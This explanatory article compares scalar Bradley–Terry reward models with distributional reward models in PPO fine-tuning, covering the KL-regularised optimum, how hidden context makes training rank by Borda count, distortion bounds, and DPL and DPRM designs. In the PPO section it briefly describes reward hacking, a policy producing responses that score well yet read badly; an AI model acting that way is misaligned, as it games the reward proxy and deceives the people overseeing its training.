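# Distributional preference learning compared with scalar reward models in PPO fine-tuning of language models

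## What are scalar and distributional reward models, and what does PPO do with them?

A reward model is trained on human preferences to score a language model's responses to prompts. Developers use it to fine-tune a language model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and became widely known through ChatGPT.

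The usual reward model is scalar and outputs one number per response. A distributional reward model outputs a probability distribution over scores, such as the shares of people who would find the response helpful, useless or harmful. The distribution can show how much people disagree about a response, which a single number can't. But PPO accepts only one number per response, so the distribution must first be reduced to a single number, and the extra information can change the policy only if it affects that number.

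### The fine-tuning pipeline

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on prompts paired with good responses until it answers the question instead. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT, the model whose recipe ChatGPT followed.

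The next step is to collect preferences. A model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one, which most people find far easier than writing a good response. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is. Anthropic's early Claude data, for example, used an eight-point scale with no tie. But as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course, almost everyone reduces the judgment to a chosen response and a rejected one. The resulting dataset consists of triples of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. These triples omit how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response and, usually, who the annotator was.

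To build the reward model, developers take a copy of the fine-tuned model and add a small linear layer. This layer converts the model's internal state at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a number. InstructGPT's reward model learned from human comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning, used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of the annotators.

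### From comparisons to scores

Annotators supply choices, while the reward model has to output scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x,y), and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

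The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of this loss over the dataset:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that an annotator will choose the higher-scoring response. If the annotator does, the loss is about 0.31, and the training step widens the gap slightly because the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.27. If the annotator chooses the other response, the loss is about 1.31, and the step narrows the gap with a larger gradient of magnitude 0.73. Over many labels of the same pair, these gradients cancel when 73% of annotators choose the higher-scoring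 response. The gap between two scores therefore represents the share of annotators who choose the higher-scoring response, expressed as log-odds.

The scores have no natural zero. If two responses to a prompt score 1.2 and 0.2, scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would fit the same data equally well. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so the offset can differ from prompt to prompt. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt.

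### PPO, step by step

The reinforcement learning stage looks for a policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the expectation runs over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy itself writes. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL coefficient β sets the price of that movement. The penalty is there because the reward model is a stand-in for human judgment and is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. A policy free to wander can find responses that score well and read badly, a failure that goes by the name of reward hacking.

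For a single prompt, PPO runs through these steps:

1. The policy writes a response, one token at a time.
2. The reward model reads the finished response and returns its score. Say it is 1.2.
3. The reference model, frozen, computes how probable each of those tokens would have been under the old behaviour. At every token the trainer subtracts β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. If the logarithms add up to 6 and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.3 and the response earns a net 0.9.
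4. A further model, the critic, predicts at each token how much net reward is still to come. The difference between the reward that follows and the prediction is the advantage. If the critic predicted 0.5 at the start, the first token's advantage is +0.4, and PPO makes that token more likely. Had the critic predicted 1.3, the very same response would have counted as a disappointment.
5. PPO updates the policy, within limits. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it, and A the advantage. PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A, where clip cuts ρ off at the two bounds. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops receiving any push once it has become 20% more likely, and a token with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely.

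Trainers typically take one to four gradient steps on a batch of responses, then sample new ones from the policy. They train the critic at the same time by reducing the squared error of its predictions. Most implementations also use a more elaborate advantage estimate that blends the critic's predictions across several tokens to reduce noise.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty grows with the policy's total distance from the reference model, however many batches it took to get there.

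Lambert describes two implementation practices that can affect comparisons of reward models. InstructGPT initialized its critic from the reward model's weights, and later projects copied this, so changing the reward model can also change the critic. Many implementations also rescale rewards, for example to zero mean and unit variance, which can remove some of the difference between two reward models before PPO uses the rewards.

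### The policy at the optimum

The objective has an exact solution, which makes it possible to reason about what a reward model does to a policy without running PPO at all. For one prompt, the objective is the policy's average of r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this in turns the objective into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The policy has no influence on the first term. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the best policy satisfies

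π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by an exponential bonus for its score, and renormalise.

Go back to the two responses with scores 1.2 and 0.2, and suppose that the reference model is equally likely to write either and never writes anything else. With β = 1 the optimal policy writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. With β = 0.5 the figure is 88%. With β = 0.1 the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and a preference that 27 annotators in 100 did not share has become a near-certainty. (A real PPO run stops somewhere short of this optimum.)

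The formula also shows that the optimal policy depends on the reward model only through r(x,y). If a distributional reward model and a scalar one give the same r for every response, they have the same optimal policy, even though the distributional model predicts more than a single number. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change this policy, because Z(x) cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the spread of a reward model's scores affects how strongly it shifts the policy at a given β.

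### Where PPO stands in 2026

PPO is no longer the default. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the release announcement of a widely used training library, describes the field's move from PPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) and then to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The Hugging Face documentation now marks the library's PPO trainer as experimental, though other frameworks, including OpenRLHF and verl, still offer PPO. PPO's computational demands are part of the reason for the move. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) cites its need for four models (policy, critic, reward model and reference model) and its unstable training.

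DPO fits the policy directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, so a distributional one has no obvious place in it. GRPO, by contrast, can use a reward model. It drops the critic, samples a group of responses to each prompt from the policy, and computes each response's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. For mathematics or code, an automatic verifier can supply the score. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists either a reward model or such a verifier as GRPO's source of scores. The final training stage of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used both, with reward models covering general preferences.

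So a change of reward model can also matter under GRPO. Standardising rewards within the group removes differences of offset and scale, but the updates still change if a distributional reward model ranks the responses differently. The KL penalty is less dependable under GRPO. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (Pan, 2026), a study of seven open training frameworks, reports that TRL sets the KL coefficient β to zero by default. With β at zero, the formula above no longer applies, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy near its starting point.

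### Two responses with the same average

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, built a distributional reward model, the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM), that predicts what share of people would put a response in each of six categories. Each category carries a fixed value. A helpful and harmless response is worth 1, a moderately helpful and harmless one 0.5, and an unhelpful and harmful one −3, with the other three in between. (Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, learns its distributions from pairwise comparisons instead.)

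Suppose someone asks for advice about back pain, and eight people score two possible answers. The cautious answer recommends rest and seeing a doctor. All eight people find it moderately helpful and harmless and score it 0.5, so its average is 0.5. The blunt answer recommends a full exercise programme. Seven people find it helpful and harmless and score it 1, but the eighth, who has a slipped disc, finds it unhelpful and harmful and scores it −3. Its average is (7 × 1 − 3)/8, which is also 0.5.

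DPRM would pass PPO the expected reward, which is the same for both answers. A more cautious designer might instead use a low quantile, such as the 10th percentile, which would give the blunt answer a score of −3. A scalar reward model trained on comparisons would favour the blunt answer. Seven of the eight people would choose it, so the Bradley–Terry loss would fit a reward ln 7, or about 1.95, higher than the other answer's. The table gives the optimal policy for each case, with β = 0.5 and a reference model that writes only these two answers, equally often.

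| Number passed to PPO | Cautious answer | Blunt answer | Optimal odds, cautious to blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry score from comparisons | 0 | 1.95 | 1 to 49 |
| Mean of the distribution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 10th percentile of the distribution | 0.5 | −3 | about 1,100 to 1 |

The three rows use different scales, so the exact odds deserve little weight, but the direction matters. The same eight opinions produce one policy that favours the blunt answer, one that favours no answer, and one that almost never gives the blunt answer. The Bradley–Terry row differs from the mean because each comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. The slipped disc therefore counts no more than anyone else's mild preference for detail. This brings the score close to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it is preferred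 to the others.

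## What does a scalar reward model learn when people disagree?

In the back-pain example, the reward model receives no information about the eighth person's slipped disc, so it must give the blunt answer one score for all eight people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a preference label but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper proves that, with hidden context, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, which can differ from ranking them by average benefit. It also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so distributional reward models have this limit too.

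### Hidden context

Let u(a,z) be the utility of response a when the hidden context is z. Each comparison comes with its own z, drawn from some distribution, and the annotator chooses the response with the higher utility for that z. The share of comparisons in which a beats b is then

p(a,b) = P(u(a,z) > u(b,z)), with ties counting as half.

The expected utility of a response, ū(a), is the average of u(a,z) over z. The training data, however, depend only on p(a,b).

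Siththaranjan and colleagues describe four sources of hidden context. The first is partial observability, where annotators may have information that the reward model lacks, such as the date. The second is a mixture of objectives, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where annotators judged helpfulness in some comparisons and harmlessness in others. The third is a diverse population, where z is the annotator's identity. The fourth is irrational or noisy choice, where z is a random error that an annotator makes in judging each response.

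### Bradley–Terry training ranks by Borda count

With n possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of response a is

BC(a) = (1/n) · Σ_b p(a,b),

where the sum includes a itself, at ½. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these conditions, r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b).

The proof starts from the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, where the derivative with respect to every score is zero. For response a, this condition is

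Σ_{b≠a} σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_{b≠a} p(a,b).

The right side adds up the shares of comparisons that response a wins against each of the other responses, and the left side adds up the shares that the reward model predicts. Adding ½ to both sides and dividing by n turns the right side into BC(a). The left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(b)) over all n responses b. Because f is the same for every response and always increases with t, a higher Borda count means a higher score and vice versa. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this short version of the proof and traces the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

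Siththaranjan and colleagues give a three-option example in which Borda count and expected utility rank the options differently. The last row of the table adds the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, with C set to zero.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
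| Expected utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has more than twice the expected utility of B, but the reward model scores B higher. In this example, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C. The majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher expected utility, so majority rule does not explain the reward model's ranking.

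The reversal happens because no single set of scores fits these shares. On a Bradley–Terry scale, if 60% choose A over B and 90% choose B over C, then 93% should choose A over C, but only 60% do. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows when a Bradley–Terry model can represent such data. Here, the best-fitting scores lower A and predict that 54% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% do. PPO can then magnify the error. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three options equally often, the optimal policy writes B about four times as often as A.

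The ranking also depends on which responses annotators compared. If C made up less than a quarter of the sampled responses instead of a third, A would have the higher Borda count, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-copies can change the scores Bradley–Terry training gives to other responses. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours. Leaderboards that rank AI models by pairwise votes have a related weakness. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) measures how far choosing which models to enter (strategic nomination) can raise a model's rank under Borda count.

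Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. They learn from limited data, and because one network scores every response, changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less. Borda count is therefore best understood as the ranking that Bradley–Terry training would approach with plenty of data and a flexible model.

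### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This helps most users slightly, but low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

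Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20%, the low-income students, gain 20. Mentioning it raises average utility by 3.2. But only 20% of users prefer the mention, so its Bradley–Terry score is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, relative to leaving it out. The score would still be −1.4 if the low-income students gained 2,000.

A second identity shows why. Borda count can also be written as

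BC(a) = E_z[F_z(u(a,z))],

where F_z(v) is the share of responses that are worth less than v in context z, with ties again counting as half. Expected utility is the same average without F_z. In effect, Borda count replaces each person's utilities with ranks before averaging them. For the 60% of people who like A best in the three-option example, the utility of 10 becomes 0.83, because A beats two of the three options and ties with itself. A utility of 1,000 would also become 0.83. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, F_z is S-shaped and nearly flat at both ends, so it compresses the differences among very good responses and among very bad ones.

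Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theory with synthetic options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number. Options from 0.8 upwards were worth either twice their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. Every option's expected utility therefore equalled its number, but the Borda count dropped from about 0.9 to 0.45 at option 0.8. The scalar model's scores closely followed the Borda count.

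The two rankings agree when hidden context affects all responses in the same way. Suppose u(a,z) equals ū(a) plus a random error, and the errors are independent and identically distributed across responses. Under a mild further condition on the errors, Bradley–Terry training then ranks responses by expected utility. A response with a higher ū beats any third response at least as often as one with a lower ū does, so its Borda count is higher. Ordinary annotator carelessness may come close to this case.

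The full distributions would not change the ranking in this case, because every response has the same spread and so its 10th percentile lies the same distance below its mean. A distributional reward model can correct the ranking only when some responses divide people more than others, as the blunt back-pain answer does.

### Is Borda count a fault?

There is a reasonable case for Borda count. Under expected utility, a few people with extreme preferences can outweigh everyone else, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be quite dangerous. Expected utility also requires a common scale on which one person's 10 means the same as another's, whereas Borda count needs only each person's ranking. Borda count also favours compromise. Option B in the table is nobody's last choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of people, so a developer who wants a chatbot that few users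 strongly dislike might well prefer B.

The main objection is that a rule that limits the influence of fanatics also limits the influence of people with a lot at stake, such as the low-income students, and comparisons don't distinguish the two groups. This seems a serious fault for medical or safety advice, where strong objections often reflect real harm, but it may be an advantage for questions of tone.

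A drawback of compromise is that a bland answer can beat a distinctive one that some people love and others hate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the training loss, as well as deliberate safety tuning, may explain why some models feel like "the safe average". This is a theoretical prediction, and other parts of training could also make models bland.

Annotators can also benefit from labelling dishonestly under Borda count. In the three-option example, people who prefer A to B and B to C can help A by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. This lowers B's Borda count without affecting A's. If slightly more than 10% of all annotators did this, A would overtake B. Siththaranjan and colleagues base this concern on a known property of the voting rule, not on observed cheating. Paid annotators may have little reason to cheat, but an organised group of users giving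 feedback on a public chatbot might have more.

Processing the labels differently changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. It would put A first in the three-option example, but it would not help the low-income students, because they are outvoted and their preferences are then dropped from the data. The number of labels per pair may matter too. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. The Borda theorem instead assumes enough labels to know exactly what share of people prefer each option in a pair.

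### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover expected utility from these comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations choosing between responses A and B. Response A is worth 0 to everyone. In the first population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so its average is 1. In the second, B is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the other half, so its average is −1. Half the people choose B in both populations. The data are therefore identical, so any algorithm must give both populations the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them.

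Distributional reward models that learn from comparisons have the same limit, although they can sometimes improve on a scalar model. Suppose such a model gives each option in the three-option example a normal distribution, with means of 5.6, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 20, 0.55 and 0.55. It then predicts that 59% of people choose A over B, 61% choose A over C and 90% choose B over C, very close to the true shares. A's wide distribution explains why A does no better against C than against B. The means also rank A first, as expected utility does.

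If the 60% who like A valued it at 3.5 instead of 10, everyone would still make the same choices, so the training data and the fitted distributions would stay the same. But A's expected utility would be 2.1, below B's 2.8, so the scalar model would rank the top two options correctly and the distributional model would reverse them. The comparisons fit both cases equally well, and the distributional model favours A only because it assumes normal distributions.

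A model that learns from ratings, such as DPRM, can avoid this limit, but its designer has to assign a value to each rating category.

Comparisons also leave the cause of disagreement unclear. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split has at least three possible explanations. Every annotator may be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer each response, or all may be indifferent but forced to choose. One anonymous label per annotator can't distinguish these explanations. Asking the same annotator twice helps, because people with firm preferences repeat their answers, while people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time. Offering a "no preference" option identifies annotators who are indifferent. Saravanan and colleagues tested these remedies only on synthetic data.

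### How much average utility can be lost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss as distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the learned policy's average utility, for the worst possible population. A distortion of 2 means that people could get only half the achievable average utility.

In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user chooses a over b with probability σ(s·(u(a) − u(b))). The larger s is, the more consistently people choose the response they prefer. Such choices carry some information about strength of preference, because people rarely choose against a strong preference. But with one comparison per user, the data determine only the average of σ(s·(u(a) − u(b))) across users, while the goal is the average of u(a) − u(b). Since σ flattens for large differences, strong preferences again get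 too little weight.

Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when each user makes one comparison and there are many possible responses. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, s is about 4.6 and D is about 2.3.

An example shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. When s is 4.6, people split about evenly on every pair of responses, so the data don't favor any response. Yet A has an average utility of 0.19, compared with about 0.08 for each of the others.

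Bradley–Terry training has a worse guarantee. Without a KL limit, its distortion can exceed D but never D², which is about 5.5 in this case. With a KL limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with s. The proof uses a popular response, C, that appears in most comparisons but that the reference model almost never writes. The scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. A tiny minority loves B and chooses it over C, which lifts B's score above A's even though A has a much higher average utility. Because the KL limit keeps the policy from writing C often, the policy moves towards B.

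This failure requires preference data that differ greatly from the reference model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the worst case is when the two match. Because their bounds describe worst cases, the bounds also don't predict the loss in a typical fine-tuning run.

They show that Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee, D. NLHF trains the policy to win pairwise comparisons against other policies, without reducing the comparisons to scores. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested NLHF on human ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, far below the worst-case figures above. A method that also knew which groups each person belonged to reduced it to 1.08. Group membership revealed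 part of the hidden context, so the method could serve different coffees to different groups.

Another solution is to ask each person more than once. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies users who repeatedly compare the same two options on the same task. Ranking options by average utility requires a number of repeats that grows with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two options, and that many repeats is also enough. The requirement is modest in theory, but existing data fall short of it. A January 2024 dataset from the chatbot leaderboard LM Arena has about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Halpern and colleagues suggest that response times may also indicate strength of preference. The usual preference triples contain neither repeated answers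 nor response times, so a distributional reward model trained on them must rely partly on the shape its designer assumes.

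## How is a reward model trained to predict a distribution?

A distributional reward model can use the same network as a scalar one, with a different final layer and loss. The main designs use one of two kinds of training data. Distributional preference learning (DPL) learns from comparisons, as a scalar reward model does, while DPRM and quantile reward models learn from ratings, which score each response on its own.

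The choice of data matters more than the shape of the output. Ratings can show directly how opinions of a response are distributed. But with comparisons, many distributions fit the same data equally well, and some of them rank the responses in opposite orders.

### Fitting distributions to comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed two versions of DPL. In the mean-and-variance version, the final layer outputs two numbers for each response: the mean μ and the standard deviation s of a normal distribution of utilities. To predict a comparison, the model treats each response's utility as a separate random draw and asks how often a's draw would be the higher one. The difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, so

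P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The loss, known as a probit loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If s were the same for every response, this would be an ordinary scalar reward model with a slightly different curve in place of the logistic one.

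Suppose a has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and b has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The difference then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model predicts that 84% of annotators will choose a. The loss is 0.17 if the annotator chooses a and 1.84 if the annotator chooses b. If a's standard deviation were 1.83 instead, the prediction would drop to 69% and the losses would become 0.37 and 1.18. The wider distribution raises the loss by 0.20 when the annotator chooses a, but lowers it by 0.66 when the annotator chooses b. Training therefore narrows both distributions when the annotator chooses the option with the higher mean and widens them otherwise. This is how option A in the three-option example gets its wide distribution.

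The categorical version has ten outputs, which a softmax turns into probabilities for ten evenly spaced utilities (bins) from 0 to 1. Its predicted probability adds up every combination of bins:

P(a preferred to b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) · pⱼ(b) · wᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is 1 if bin i is higher than bin j, ½ if they are the same bin and 0 otherwise. Take the two back-pain answers. Suppose the model puts 7/8 of the blunt answer's probability in the top bin and 1/8 in the bottom bin, and all of the cautious answer's probability in the sixth. It then predicts that 87.5% of people will choose the blunt answer, which matches the seven people out of eight. If half of the cautious answer's probability moved to the top bin, ties would bring the prediction down to 66%.

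Unlike a normal distribution, a categorical distribution can have two peaks, but it was less stable in training. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore subtracted 0.1 times the distribution's entropy from the loss. This entropy bonus favours distributions that spread probability over many bins.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, in which the labelling objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) is the hidden context. At first the context was not really hidden, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and the reward models could infer the objective from them. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labelled by the original objective as a check, it agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time.

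### What the comparisons leave open

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* proves that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of the KL divergence between the actual and predicted shares of choices. The same algebra applies to both DPL losses, because they are also log-probabilities of choices. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, once a model predicts the actual shares, no further change to its distributions can lower the loss.

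In the mean-and-variance version, multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. Bradley–Terry scores can't be rescaled this way, because a gap of 1 always means a 73% predicted preference for the higher-scored response. The multiplier can also differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. Larger rewards make the KL penalty relatively weaker, so PPO could move the policy much further on some prompts than on others for reasons unrelated to preferences. In practice, the scale must depend on the network's starting weights, its regularisation and its tendency to treat similar prompts alike.

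The standard deviations are hard to determine too. For n responses to one prompt, the model must set n means and n standard deviations, which leaves 2n − 2 unknowns once an offset and a scale are fixed. The data contain one measurement for each pair, the share of labels that favour one response over the other, so there are n(n−1)/2 shares in all. Two responses give one share for two unknowns, and three give three shares for four unknowns. The counts first match at four responses, with six of each, and all six pairs then need many labels. HH-RLHF has two responses per conversation, so the model can learn a response's standard deviation only by generalising from similar responses to other prompts.

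The means have a cleaner interpretation, though perhaps not the one a designer would want. With normal distributions, a beats b more than half the time exactly when μ(a) is greater than μ(b). So if the model fits the shares, its means rank the responses by majority vote in each pair. In the Pell Grant example, only 20% of users want the chatbot to mention the grant, so the mention must get the lower mean, however much the low-income students need it. The blunt back-pain answer must likewise get a higher mean than the cautious one, although their average ratings are equal. In the three-option example the means recover the order of expected utility only because the majorities happen to agree with it. (Where majorities run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, no set of means fits.)

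The categorical DPL loss doesn't determine the values of the bins, because it depends only on which of two bins is higher. Changing the values from 0, 1, 2 and so on to 0, 1, 1,000 and so on would leave the loss the same but could change the mean. The three-option example shows how much the mean depends on these values. People's utilities in that example take five values (0, 1, 2, 3 and 10), which a model with five evenly spaced bins can represent as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows that fit and two others. In all three, option A has 60% of its probability at 1 and 40% at 0.

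| Fit | Option B | Option C | Means of A, B, C | Ranking by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bins, utilities in their true order | 90% at 0.75, 10% at 0.25 | all at 0.5 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 | B, A, C |
| Five bins, with some ties | 7% at 1, 83% at 0.5, 10% at 0 | all at 0.25 | 0.60, 0.48, 0.25 | A, B, C |
| Ten bins | 90% at 8/9, 10% at 1/9 | all at 7/9 | 0.60, 0.81, 0.78 | B, C, A |

All three fits predict the true shares of 60%, 60% and 90%, so they have the same loss. In the top row, even spacing puts the utility of 10 only one step above 3, and the mean repeats the Borda order. The middle row has the order of expected utility, but nothing in the data favours it. The bottom row puts A last, even though most people prefer it to either alternative. The entropy bonus favours the five-bin fit with ties over the other five-bin fit because B's probability covers three bins instead of two, but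 this is little reason to believe its ranking.

Ranking responses by mean utility is certain to match ranking by Borda count if the model fits the shares and its predicted utilities, pooled across all responses, fill the bins evenly. When the model fits the shares, a response's Borda count is the average percentile of its draws in this pool. When the pool also fills the bins evenly, percentiles rise in equal steps from bin to bin, so the mean gives the same ranking. A designer who uses the mean of categorical DPL to avoid Borda count may therefore still get the Borda ranking.

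### Two separate draws for one annotator

Both versions of DPL draw the two utilities independently, but the same annotator reads both responses. A generous annotator may like both more than other people do, and an annotator who cares mainly about harm may mark one up and the other down. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) makes the related criticism that DPL averages over the hidden context separately for each response, so it cannot represent an annotator whose outlook persists from one judgment to the next.

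The statistical ancestor of the probit loss did allow for this. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone included the correlation r between a person's reactions to the two things compared. With that term, the variance of the difference is

s(a)² + s(b)² − 2r·s(a)·s(b).

DPL in effect sets r, the correlation between people's opinions of the two responses, to zero. Suppose the true standard deviations are both 1, the means differ by 1 and r is 0.8, as it might be if annotators differ mostly in generosity. The difference then has a standard deviation of 0.63, and 94% of people choose the better response. To predict 94% with the same gap between the means, DPL needs standard deviations of 0.45. If r is −0.8, as it might be when helpfulness and harmlessness pull in opposite directions, only 70% choose the better response and DPL needs standard deviations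 of 1.34. The fitted standard deviations therefore understate how much people's opinions of each response vary when r is positive and overstate it when r is negative.

Estimating r from the same data would not work. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal correlations in a probit model, even after the offset and scale are fixed, and recommends asking people for the best of three responses instead. For example, if half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if people ranked the three at random. Asking for the best of three distinguishes these cases, because nobody in the divided population picks B, while a third of people in the random one do.

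Another option is to record who gave each label. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) feeds several comparisons by the same annotator into an encoder, which infers a distribution over a hidden variable for that person. The reward depends on the response and on this variable, so one draw of the variable applies to both responses in a comparison. *VRM* (2026) uses ordinary preference pairs and infers one hidden variable from the prompt, which the two responses share, and another from each response. The shared variable lets the two scores vary together, but one anonymous label per comparison is not enough to confirm that they should. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* argues more generally that a better estimator cannot recover distinctions missing from the labels.

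### Predicting shares from ratings

DPRM, the model of Li, Zhang and colleagues, avoids most of these problems by asking for ratings. Its six categories have these rewards:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 1 | −1 |
| Moderately helpful | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Unhelpful | −1 | −3 |

The training target for a response is the share of people who chose each category. Seven people chose "helpful and harmless" for the blunt back-pain answer and one chose "unhelpful and harmful", so its target is 0.875 for the first category, 0.125 for the second and zero for the rest.

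When another person rates the response, the shares change to

new share = (N × old share + l) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of people so far and l is 1 for the category that the new person chose and 0 for the others. If a ninth person also finds the blunt answer unhelpful and harmful, the shares become 7/9 and 2/9, and the expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0.11. Li and colleagues call this a Bayesian update. It is a running average, and it matches the Bayesian answer if the old shares count as N earlier observations. One side effect is that people who change their minds add a new vote without removing the old one.

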